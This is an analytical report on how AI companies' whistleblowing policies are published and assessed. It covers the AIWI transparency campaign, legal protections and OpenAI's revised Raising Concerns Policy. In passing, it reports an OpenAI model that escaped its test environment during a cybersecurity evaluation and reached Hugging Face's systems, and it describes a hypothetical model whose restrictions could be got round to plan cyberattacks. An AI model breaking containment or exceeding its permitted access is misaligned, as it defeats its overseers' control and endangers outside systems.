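# Publication and Outside Assessment of AI Developers' Whistleblowing Policies

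## What a whistleblowing policy is and what outsiders can learn from one

Whistleblowing occurs when an insider, usually an employee, reports suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. A whistleblowing policy is a company's written rules for who may report what, to whom, how the company handles reports, and how it protects the people who make them. The policy is part of a larger whistleblowing system, which also includes the staff who receive reports, the hotlines and web forms, the investigations, and how managers respond to concerns. An internal channel is any route for raising a concern inside the company. External reporting means taking the concern outside, to a regulator, a legislature or the public. Retaliation is adverse treatment of a person for raising a concern.

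Most AI developers keep the text of their whistleblowing policies private. Outsiders want to read these policies because, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, often only the people who helped build a model can identify the risks it poses. If their warnings never leave the company, a regulator may never learn that there was a risk to ask about.

### Four yardsticks

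Anyone judging a policy needs something to compare it with, and four general documents serve the purpose. None of them is about AI.

*Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives guidance to organisations of every kind. It divides the work into four stages: receiving reports, assessing them, addressing them and concluding cases. It also has chapters on indicators, internal audit and management review, since ISO treats whistleblowing as a process that a company should measure. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022), written for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, sets out twenty principles that go beyond both ISO 37002 and European law in several places. The International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines (ICC, 2022) are five pages long and leave several hard choices to each company.

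The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or Whistleblowing Directive, is binding law. Member states had until December 2021 to bring it into force, and it requires private employers with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. These two deadlines come up often in assessments, and ICC treats the same periods as typical.

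### The parts of a policy

Norwell is a hypothetical company that trains AI models. In its safety framework, a published set of commitments on testing for and limiting severe risks, it promises to test for dangerous capabilities before every release. Ines, an engineer there, discovers that her team released a model without doing these tests.

A policy has to define whom it covers. If Norwell's policy covers "employees" and Ines works through a contractor, it doesn't apply to her. The Directive covers contractors' staff, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, former workers and job applicants.

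A policy also sets out what a person may report. If Norwell limits its policy to violations of law, the skipped tests may fall outside it, but Norwell could also include breaches of its own safety framework. ISO's definition of wrongdoing is broad enough to cover breaches of an organisation's own policies and risks to public safety. The Directive is narrower, covering acts that are unlawful, or that defeat the purpose of the rules, in listed areas of EU law such as product safety, consumer protection and network security. The usual test is reasonable belief, so Ines keeps her protection if she makes an honest mistake.

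Ines also needs a channel for her report, and Norwell might offer her manager, a compliance mailbox and a web form run by an outside firm. Terracol wants line managers on the list because staff go to them most, but with a warning that a manager may be less impartial and less able to protect her identity than a dedicated office. Terracol also asks for at least one channel that accepts anonymous reports, with a way to send questions back. ICC lets each company decide whether to accept anonymous reports, and the Directive leaves that decision to member states. Allowing anonymity might attract more unfounded reports. In figures that Terracol cites from Navex, a vendor of reporting systems, investigators substantiated 39 per cent of anonymous reports and 50 per cent of reports from people who gave their names, which suggests a moderate difference.

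Someone has to receive the report and investigate it. Suppose Norwell sends every report to its general counsel. This works badly if the general counsel approved the release, so a careful policy names a second recipient, such as the chair of a board committee, for reports about the first recipient. Terracol would have the officer in charge answer directly to the board as well as to the head of the organisation.

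A deadline clause might read: "We will acknowledge your report within seven days and update you within three months." Under the Directive, feedback means information on the action the company plans or has taken, and why, so Norwell could meet the deadline without having finished the investigation. ICC thinks it is normally unwise to give the reporter any details of the findings, while Terracol wants the reporter to hear the findings and comment on them before the case closes.

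Confidentiality is different from anonymity. Under a confidentiality clause, the investigator knows that the report came from Ines but does not tell her director. However the clause is worded, the director can still guess if only three people knew about the skipped tests.

The retaliation clause forbids the company to punish Ines. A thin clause reads "we do not tolerate retaliation", while a fuller one gives examples, such as dismissal, a lost promotion, a poor review or a transfer off the project. The Directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation, including psychiatric referral. An appeal clause lets Ines ask someone else to review the case if the investigator closes it too quickly. Terracol recommends an appeal clause, but ICC's guidelines and the Directive's list of internal procedures do not include one.

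Finally, a policy should set out external rights. It could state, for example, that Ines may go to a regulator without asking Norwell first and that her confidentiality agreement does not prevent this. The Directive lets a whistleblower go straight to the authorities, but it protects public disclosure only under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public interest or an earlier report to the authorities that did not lead to appropriate action in time. ICC advises companies to recommend the internal channel first while being open about the right to report externally.

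These disagreements affect any scoring. A policy with no anonymous channel and no appeal can meet ICC's criteria but fail Terracol's, so "best practice" means little unless the assessor specifies whose criteria they are using.

### Public, good, working

A whistleblowing policy raises three separate questions that people often confuse: whether outsiders can read it, whether the text is good, and whether the system behind it works. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, keeps them apart on its campaign page, *AI Companies*, where its transparency levels rate only what a company discloses.

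Suppose Norwell has an excellent policy, posted on its website, with every part described above. Ines reports the skipped tests through the web form. Norwell meets every deadline in the policy, acknowledging her report on day six and telling her politely in week eleven that it has looked into the matter. But the compliance officer who handled the case had no training in evaluating AI models and no budget to hire someone who did, so he asked Ines's director, who told him the tests were unnecessary. Over the following months, other people get the interesting work on the next model.

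Tarrant, a rival, has a half-page policy that tells staff to talk to their manager or the legal department. Nobody outside the company has seen it. When an engineer there makes the same report, her manager stops the release that afternoon and the company runs the tests. An outsider comparing documents would rank Norwell first because they would have none from Tarrant.

Norwell's failure is a common one. AIWI's list of common gaps between policy and practice includes informal retaliation, under-resourced investigations, staff who do not know about the channels, and managers who ignore the procedure. One respondent to its anonymous survey of AI insiders expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels, and thought open retaliation such as dismissal less likely. AIWI quotes such answers without reporting how many respondents gave them, so they show that the fear exists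 but not how common it is.

The published text of a policy is better evidence of its weaknesses than of its strengths. If Norwell's policy covered only violations of law, a reader could conclude with some confidence that the company had promised Ines nothing about a skipped test. A good clause shows that the company has committed itself in writing, but not whether it keeps the commitment.

An outsider needs results for that. Terracol asks organisations to publish, every year, the number of reports, what they did about them, how long the cases took, how many people complained of retaliation, and what surveys found about trust in the system. ICC also encourages organisations to publish statistics and carry out periodic audits. Transparency International has since added guidance on monitoring, which the Whistleblowing International Network's *TI & TI Ireland Publish New Guidance and Blog* (2025)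 dates to June 2025. Even good statistics need careful interpretation, because a year with no reports might mean either that there was nothing to report or that nobody dared to report it.

### Risks that break no law

Much of what worries AI staff is legal. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections deal with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

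Bullock and Arnold consider a hypothetical company whose own tests show that its new model can be made to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks with a little effort to get round its restrictions. With competitors close behind, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and goes ahead. Bullock and Arnold say it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, though an enterprising prosecutor might secure a conviction on some charge after a disaster. In mid-2025, they doubted that an employee fired for confidentially reporting the matter to a government agency would have any legal recourse.

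A real incident has since come close to the hypothetical. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Had an employee foreseen this and warned the government, they write, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. (Koch founded AIWI, so the article comes from a party to the campaign, though its account of the law largely agrees with Bullock and Arnold's.)

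The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Most protections for private-sector workers cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects private employees who report violations of law to an agency or inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states; Bullock and Arnold also cite Illinois, whose statute covers substantial and specific dangers. California has since added SB 53, which protects some reports of catastrophic AI risk. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of AI dangers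 nationally, but the bill was still pending in August 2026.

Norwell has broken a promise in its own safety framework. Unless the skipped tests also broke a statute, general whistleblower law may not cover Ines's report, and the company's whistleblowing policy may be the only rule that does. Bullock and Arnold advise against laws that make protection depend on a breach of the company's own framework, because a company with a strict framework would then face more protected reports than a company with a vague one, and developers would have a reason to write vague ones. They would instead base protection on how serious and likely the danger is.

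In Europe the gap is smaller. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission said that the Directive's protection against retaliation would cover reports of AI Act infringements from 2 August 2026. The explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity protection. The Directive's protection would still not cover a report that a developer broke a voluntary promise that goes further than the AI Act.

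### What a promise is worth in court

Most American employment is at will, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids the reason. The rule is in the labour code of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered.

Suppose Norwell dismisses Ines a month after her report. She needs a legal ground to win in court. Section 1102.5 could supply one if she had reported a violation of law. If she reported only a breach of the safety framework, she may have nothing to rely on except the company's promise not to retaliate, and she would have to persuade a court that the promise was part of her contract. She could succeed, because the California Supreme Court accepted in *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988) that an employer's policies and practices can create an implied promise not to dismiss without good cause. But many employers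 have staff sign an express at-will term, which courts generally give great weight, or state in the policy that it creates no contract. The company can usually also rewrite the policy later, and an arbitration clause may send the dispute to a private hearing.

The Directive puts a European employee in a much stronger position if her report falls within its scope. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds for its action. No contract, company policy or arbitration clause can waive these rights.

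An unenforceable promise can still have some effect. Managers may follow it, and once it is public, journalists and prospective employees can hold the company to it. But staff may mistake it for a legal right and take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Terracol therefore asks organisations to tell staff which protections come from the law and which are "a voluntary higher commitment", and AIWI asks for a clear statement that the policy creates "individually enforceable rights", and for whom. If an American company's policy has no such statement, it is safer to read its anti-retaliation clause as a statement of intent.

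## The 2025 campaign for AI companies to publish their policies

The campaign grew out of a dispute over what former employees were allowed to say. In May 2024, according to The Information, OpenAI faced a backlash over a little-known rule requiring departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, to keep equity they had already earned. It has since dropped the rule. On 4 June, insiders published an open letter about unregulated risks, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI.

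The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets were protected. They would not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

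None of these commitments involves publishing a policy, but a condition in the last one gives outsiders a reason to care about companies' internal processes. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first, and they claimed the freedom to go public until then. Judging a leak by that rule requires knowing whether the company's process was adequate, which is hard to tell if its rules are private.

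OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, this was a few months after insiders complained that the company's agreements seemed to require them to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. No other leading developer published its own policy for more than a year afterward.

AIWI, then a year old and until recently called OAISIS, launched its Publish Your Policies campaign on 30 July 2025 at the National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill in Washington. Its press release, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. It credited OpenAI with having already published its policy and called on the other five to do the same.

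*Call on AI Companies*, which AIWI posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the launch, lists all the supporters: 24 organisations and 11 individuals. Some of the organisations work on whistleblowing, such as Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center. Others work on AI, such as Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. The individuals include the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig; Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on ISO 37002; Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the 2024 letter; and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had endorsed it.

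Not all of these supporters are independent. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German nonprofit, hosts AIWI, and the Future of Life Institute grades the same companies in its AI Safety Index. Nobody on the list represents a targeted company. AIWI says that every insider it had spoken to favoured publication, but it doesn't say how many there were.

### What the three levels measure

AIWI rates companies on three levels of disclosure, with Level 1 as its minimum demand and Level 2 as the goal.

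At Level 0, a company says little more than that it has a policy. It can reach this level by stating "we have a whistleblowing policy", making a general promise not to retaliate, and giving an email address or hotline number. AIWI considers this insufficient because it gives outsiders nothing of substance to evaluate.

At Level 1, the text is public. AIWI looks for:

- the policy documents themselves, including any separate versions for different countries;
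- a clear statement from senior leaders that the policy is active and maintained, and that following it is essential to the company's culture;
- a statement that the policy creates individually enforceable rights, and for whom;
- a definition of who is protected and what counts as wrongdoing, with the most relevant underlying policies, such as a safety framework, also public;
- the reporting channels and investigation procedures, with deadlines, appeals and the people or departments responsible;
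- details of how the company guarantees independence;
- measures to protect and support people who report;
- an explanation of the right to report to authorities and to the public.

AIWI calls these items examples and applied them loosely. In practice, a "yes" at Level 1 has meant that the company put its policy online. OpenAI got a "yes" at Level 1 for its 2024 policy, although AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) later found that the policy made no commitment to keep whistleblowers informed and left the legal force of its promises unclear.

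At Level 2, a company publishes measurements of how its whistleblowing system performs, such as how many reports it received and how many people complained of retaliation. It also publishes evidence that it regularly reviews and improves the system, ideally through an independent audit. AIWI believes that a company that takes whistleblowing seriously already collects this information, so publishing it is a small further step.

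At the launch, all six companies were at Level 0 or above, only OpenAI was at Level 1, and none was at Level 2.

AIWI says repeatedly that these ratings measure disclosure, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show it retaliates against its staff.

AIWI does not always keep to this distinction. In its January 2026 review, it argued that the other companies' failure to publish made it unlikely that their systems were stronger than OpenAI's. In the LessWrong comments, it suggested that silence without a compelling reason might indicate how reliable a system is. But silence is weak evidence in either direction. A company with a good policy has something to gain from publishing it, but AIWI lists OpenAI, Apple and Volkswagen as companies that published after a scandal or under pressure. If trouble is what gets companies to publish, the ones that have published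 may have started with worse systems.

### The case for publication

AIWI's campaign page makes five arguments. With their premises spelled out, they run roughly as follows.

1. Many of the risks of AI are visible only to insiders, and insiders will warn others only if they can do it safely. So the public has an interest in how safe it is to report a concern at an AI company.
2. Most insiders try internal channels first, and AI companies have a record of trying to silence critics. Outsiders cannot check a private policy. So they have no good reason to trust that the channels work.
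3. Many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. Publication and open discussion would help them understand it. So publication would make them better able to raise concerns.
4. Outsiders can find faults in a public policy, companies benefit from having a better one, and the text contains no trade secrets. So publication is in the companies' own interest.
5. Companies in other industries already publish their policies, and some publish results. So AI companies can do it too, and should not wait for a scandal.

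Publishing a whistleblowing policy can help even employees who have access to it on the company's internal site, because looking there may not feel safe. One insider told AIWI that it was uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. Employees can read a public document without their managers being notified. So can people who have no access to the internal site, such as job applicants comparing employers, or a lawyer whom an employee consults before reporting. This seems to me the strongest part of the case for publication, and it hardly depends on statistics.

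### Where the figures come from

The other arguments lean on three figures, and each is narrower than the campaign makes it sound.

AIWI says that three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first tried to address their concerns internally. The SEC pays people whose tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. The three-quarters figure comes from its *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), where it applies only to current or former insiders, about 60 per cent of the 108 people who received awards that year. More than 75 per cent of these insiders had either raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb counts about 65 insiders, roughly 16 of whom fit neither description. The other 49 or so make up about 45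 per cent of all recipients, and some of them may never have reported anything inside the company.

The slip matters little because insiders are the relevant group for the campaign's purpose. Selection is a more serious limitation, since a case never reaches the SEC if the company fixes the problem after an internal report or the employee gives up. The figure therefore supports the modest claim that insiders with a serious complaint often try the company first, but it doesn't show how often internal reporting succeeds. It also concerns securities law, where an internal report can increase the award. AIWI expects the same in AI because research relies on discussion and Silicon Valley companies are used to settling concerns internally. This reasoning is plausible but untested.

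The second figure AIWI cites is from a survey of more than 1,200 companies, in which a third of those that had lost money through misconduct uncovered over 80 per cent of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (Hauser, Bretti-Rainalter and Blumer, 2021) covers 1,239 companies in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. But the third is a share of only the companies that had both a whistleblowing system and a financial loss in 2020. The percentages given for each country imply that there were about 235 such companies, and that about 77 of them passed the 80 per cent mark.

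Those companies were also reporting a share of only the losses they knew about, so the real share is lower wherever losses went undiscovered. EQS Group, which co-produced the survey, sells whistleblowing systems, and AIWI's host organisation wrote the preface. In a newer edition, summarised in EQS Group's *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025), 49 per cent of companies uncovered more than two thirds of their losses. That figure uses a lower threshold and includes complaint systems for outsiders, so it does not show an improvement over 2020.

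AIWI treats financial loss as a stand-in for misconduct in general. This is reasonable for fraud but works badly for the cases that worry AI staff, because a company that skips a safety test usually saves money.

The third figure comes from the best of the three studies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, using data from a provider of reporting systems. AIWI calls it a George Washington University study and quotes its finding that firms with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

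*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the two professors' study. Firms whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The professors found no evidence that heavier use was associated with more reports to regulators.

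These findings are associations, and good management might explain both the greater number of reports and the fewer lawsuits. Firms that used their systems more were also more profitable, and among larger firms, those with weak corporate governance used them less. Still, the study is evidence against the common assumption that many reports mean a badly behaved company, and it should reassure any company that is nervous about Level 2.

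None of the three studies measured publication. The campaign depends on a chain of steps: a company publishes its policy, outsiders criticise it, the company improves it, staff use the channel more, and the company catches more problems. There is decent evidence for the last step and almost none for the earlier ones.

AIWI names the chip-equipment maker ASML, Tata Steel, Heineken and the bank ABN Amro as companies that publish their policies, and cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. These precedents are good evidence that companies can publish this material and survive, but not that doing so makes their staff safer.

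### Objections and replies

The obvious worry about this campaign is that a company could pay for a well-written policy, publish it and get credit for it, yet still ignore whistleblowers, as Norwell ignored Ines. AIWI promised companies that published immediately recognition for meeting the minimum standard. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes mentions "paper" compliance programmes, where a hotline exists but does not function, and tests for this by reporting four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms. Even when a hotline works, people may be pressured not to use it. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, as reported by Insurance Journal (2024), 54 per cent of people who had used a hotline said they had felt pressure not to. The number of organisations without a hotline had halved over two years.

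AIWI itself calls transparency "a necessary, though not sufficient, condition" for robust protection and offers Level 2 as the remedy. Strictly speaking, even "necessary" is too strong, since Tarrant protected its engineer without publishing anything, but outsiders cannot check a company's policy without seeing the text. The remedy also works only if companies go on from Level 1 to Level 2, and none of the six has done so.

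Publication might also make companies write more cautiously. A company that expects journalists and employees' lawyers to read every line could replace "will" with "aims to" and cut its examples of retaliation. AIWI's argument about public feedback depends on the opposite happening. OpenAI is so far the only real test, and the result looks fairly good for AIWI's argument, since the company's policy grew from 3 pages to 13 and gained deadlines. But the revised policy also cites SB 53, the new Californian law, so outside criticism was not OpenAI's only reason to write more. The policy also still lacks binding language on retaliation beyond what statutes require, which is the kind of commitment a cautious lawyer would avoid.

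Company policies matter even where the law protects staff who report violations, because many of the risks AIWI cares about break no law. Staff who report those risks depend on a company policy that gives them enforceable rights. A similar question came up in the LessWrong thread, where a sympathetic commenter asked how AIWI planned to force companies to adopt protections and whether it had legislation in mind. AIWI answered that all the companies already claim to have internal channels and that American law already forbids retaliation against people who report violations of law.

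AIWI added that legal protection does not prevent retaliation. Reports may go straight to the managers involved, or to a human resources department that does not understand the reports, and a company may quietly move the whistleblower to another team. Retaliation still happens in the EU, which requires internal reporting channels.

This is a good answer to the claim that the law makes policies redundant, but it proves less about the value of publishing them. AIWI itself says that someone who reports a risk that breaks no law needs enforceable rights, and its review found that OpenAI's policy does not establish them. Publication made this gap visible, which is of some use to an employee deciding whether to report.

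AIWI also wrote in the post that it had good reason to believe several companies' policies violate the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and offered details by private message. Readers cannot assess the accusation from the post alone, which is perhaps an argument for publishing the policies.

The National Whistleblower Center signed the call, but it generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles reports, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. If that is right, an impressive public policy could draw people into a channel that harms them. AIWI shares some of this concern. It recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious, and cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not by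 itself show that reporting internally is riskier, since if most people report internally, most retaliation cases will involve internal reporters even if the risk is the same. Calling for publication is compatible with warning against internal channels as long as readers treat a published policy as something to take to a lawyer, and not as a recommendation to use the channel.

### How the companies reacted

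Koch told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. According to Transformer, AIWI had contacted the company and run a campaign asking its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Koch said AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch and was comfortable with its own legal position. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter and said some other companies were supportive.

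The letter is hard to interpret without the company's name or its account of events. The company might have objected to the demand for publication, or only to an outside group canvassing its staff. The letter does show that the campaign caused AIWI some difficulty.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. The closest thing to a stated industry objection comes from lobbying over legislation. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. This is a serious concern about what a whistleblower might reveal, and the 2024 letter includes an allowance for it, but it has little bearing on whether a company can publish a document about hotlines and deadlines.

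Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, a little over four months after the launch. Koch welcomed the fact that it had apparently acted without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. The timing is consistent with the campaign having helped, but California had also enacted SB 53 in late September, with Anthropic's support, and the Future of Life Institute had been asking for publication as well. Anthropic's policy is narrower than what AIWI requested, since it deals with breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

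OpenAI's revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is dated 12 January 2026. AIWI and a group of experts had evaluated the 2024 version, sent the findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. AIWI reports that OpenAI told it a revision was already under way before the findings arrived. The new policy includes some of AIWI's recommendations, but these follow published standards that OpenAI's lawyers could have consulted, so the overlap does not show whether AIWI influenced the revision.

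The campaign can fairly take credit for giving one company a detailed outside critique and giving journalists a simple comparison of six companies. It did not prompt OpenAI to publish its policy, since OpenAI first did so nine months before the campaign launched. The campaign's role in Anthropic's decision remains unknown.

### AIWI's ratings as of June 2026

AIWI's most recent ratings table, on the campaign page as of 26 June 2026, is the same as at the launch. Only OpenAI has a "yes" at Level 1, and all six companies have a "no" at Level 2. Anthropic still has a "no" at Level 1, half a year after it published its policy.

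AIWI's page still describes OpenAI as the only exception, probably because AIWI has not updated it, though AIWI might have decided that a policy limited to one kind of breach does not count as a whistleblowing policy. In its January 2026 review, AIWI acknowledged Anthropic's policy and said that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs. Based on the page and the review, AIWI's position is most likely that OpenAI has met Level 1, Anthropic has partly met it, and Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral remain at Level 0.

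## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and AIWI's review of it

OpenAI has published two versions of its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy. The October 2024 version is three pages long and the January 2026 version is thirteen, so outsiders can see what the company changed as well as what it promises. They can also read AIWI's critique of the policy and OpenAI's answers to a survey about the older version.

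### The dispute over exit agreements

The first version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy came out five months after a dispute over the agreements that the company gave departing staff to sign. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the dispute to Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and that the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

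Six days later, the news site Vox described the agreements. Anyone who signed could never publicly criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017. They stayed secret because almost everyone who knew about them had signed. More than 500 people may have done so, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

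Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take equity back, though Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those terms. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from theirs, except where the clause was mutual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces a later statement in which OpenAI said it still had non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. OpenAI also said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not reports made internally or to regulators.

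In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements kept staff from warning regulators, in breach of federal whistleblower law. This went beyond the dispute over criticism of the company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they objected to the employment and severance agreements as well as the nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI denied barring such disclosures. Five senators wrote to Altman, and in August Senator Chuck Grassley asked him how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. Whether the SEC acted on the complaint is not public.

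OpenAI published its policy that October, saying it "has long had" one. The published file is marked version 10.2024, so outsiders still do not know which rules applied to staff during the dispute, or how much OpenAI rewrote before publication.

### The three-page policy of October 2024

OpenAI's policy (2024) applies to its officers, employees and "extended workers", a term that includes contract staff. It makes them responsible for reporting suspected misconduct by colleagues, vendors and business partners, along with any other violation of law or company policy. Most of its examples, such as accounting tricks, leaks, bribery and harassment, would suit any large company. One covers violations of laws, regulations or company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI.

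Staff could raise concerns with their manager, human resources, any member of the legal team, or the Integrity Line, a service that takes anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI had opened the line in April 2024, a month before the dispute began. The policy also prohibited everyone at OpenAI from "seeking out the identity" of a person who had used the line anonymously. This was one of the best clauses in the document because it applied to directors as well as investigators.

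The policy forbade retaliation against anyone who reported in good faith, even if the concern turned out to be unfounded, and said anyone who retaliated could face discipline up to dismissal. It didn't define retaliation. OpenAI wrote that it "does not prohibit" anyone from reporting to the SEC, two federal labour agencies or any other agency that enforces the law.

OpenAI's handling of a report depended on how it classified the concern. Reports of misconduct went to dedicated staff for a "fair, accurate, and timely investigation", and some categories went on to the board's Audit Committee. But for "concerns about business or policy decisions", OpenAI only referred the matter to the team responsible for the subject. Its examples of such decisions included strategic priorities, the research roadmap and product launches.

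A company needs some rule like this because it cannot investigate every time an engineer disagrees with its product plans. But safety concerns at an AI developer are very often about a launch, and unless the employee could point to a broken rule, the concern went back to the people who had decided to launch.

OpenAI gave few other details of the procedure. People who gave their names when reporting a concern "may be provided with feedback", case by case, and OpenAI asked staff not to investigate anything themselves. Transformer thought the policy was vague enough to make readers wonder how much of it was public relations. It also objected that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if the matter went to court.

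OpenAI described the same policy more favorably in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute. It reported that a board member or board committee could receive reports, though the published list of channels includes neither. Asked whether the policy protected disclosures to outsiders "e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups", it chose the highest answer, "full", but added a note that mentions only government agencies. It also ticked a box to indicate that the policy covered safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy. Staff could raise such concerns, but the text did not provide for investigating them. An outsider who saw only the survey would have thought the policy stronger than it was, which is a fair reason to ask for the text.

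### What changed in January 2026

OpenAI's (2026) revision, dated 12 January, opens with definitions. "OpenAI Personnel" now includes interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. Retaliation is any adverse action taken because a person used the policy, or to discourage people from raising concerns. The examples include demotion, reduced responsibilities and a pattern of deliberate isolation. Including isolation is an improvement, since it covers the subtle treatment that one of AIWI's respondents expected. However, the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wants to punish a reporter with a poor review will naturally call it performance management, and the reporter then has to show that it wasn't honest.

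The old division between misconduct and business decisions has become two tracks.

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Where to go | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
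| Who handles it | An investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| The question they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
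| Conflict-of-interest check | Before OpenAI assigns the case | None in the text |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

The two deadlines apply only to the misconduct track, which covers reports such as padded expenses. They compare well with the EU's deadlines of seven days and three months. The safety track, which covers reports such as a dangerous model, has no deadline for a response, and OpenAI states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature".

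OpenAI says it treats safety concerns differently from misconduct because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". It wants people to discuss these concerns in research, launch and policy meetings, and offers Compliance as an additional route for those who feel uncomfortable doing so or think an issue needs more attention. This reasoning has some merit, since safety researchers often disagree about whether a test was good enough, and formally investigating every disagreement might make people more guarded in meetings. But it explains only why OpenAI doesn't treat a disagreement as misconduct, not why Compliance can acknowledge misconduct reports in two days yet sets itself no deadline for acknowledging safety concerns.

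The boundary between the tracks also moved. The 2024 text gave any violation of a company policy on AI safety as an example of misconduct. The 2026 text gives only *intentional* violations as examples, and lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's safety framework, among the AI Safety Concerns. OpenAI's general definition of misconduct still covers conduct that violates "OpenAI policy", so an employee could argue that a careless breach counts too, although the more specific wording suggests it does not.

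The anti-retaliation promise applies to both tracks. The policy defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention, so the promise covers an employee who raises a concern about a lawful but dangerous decision. This definition may be the most valuable sentence in the document for reports of risks that break no law, though the promise may be hard to enforce, like any such promise in American employment.

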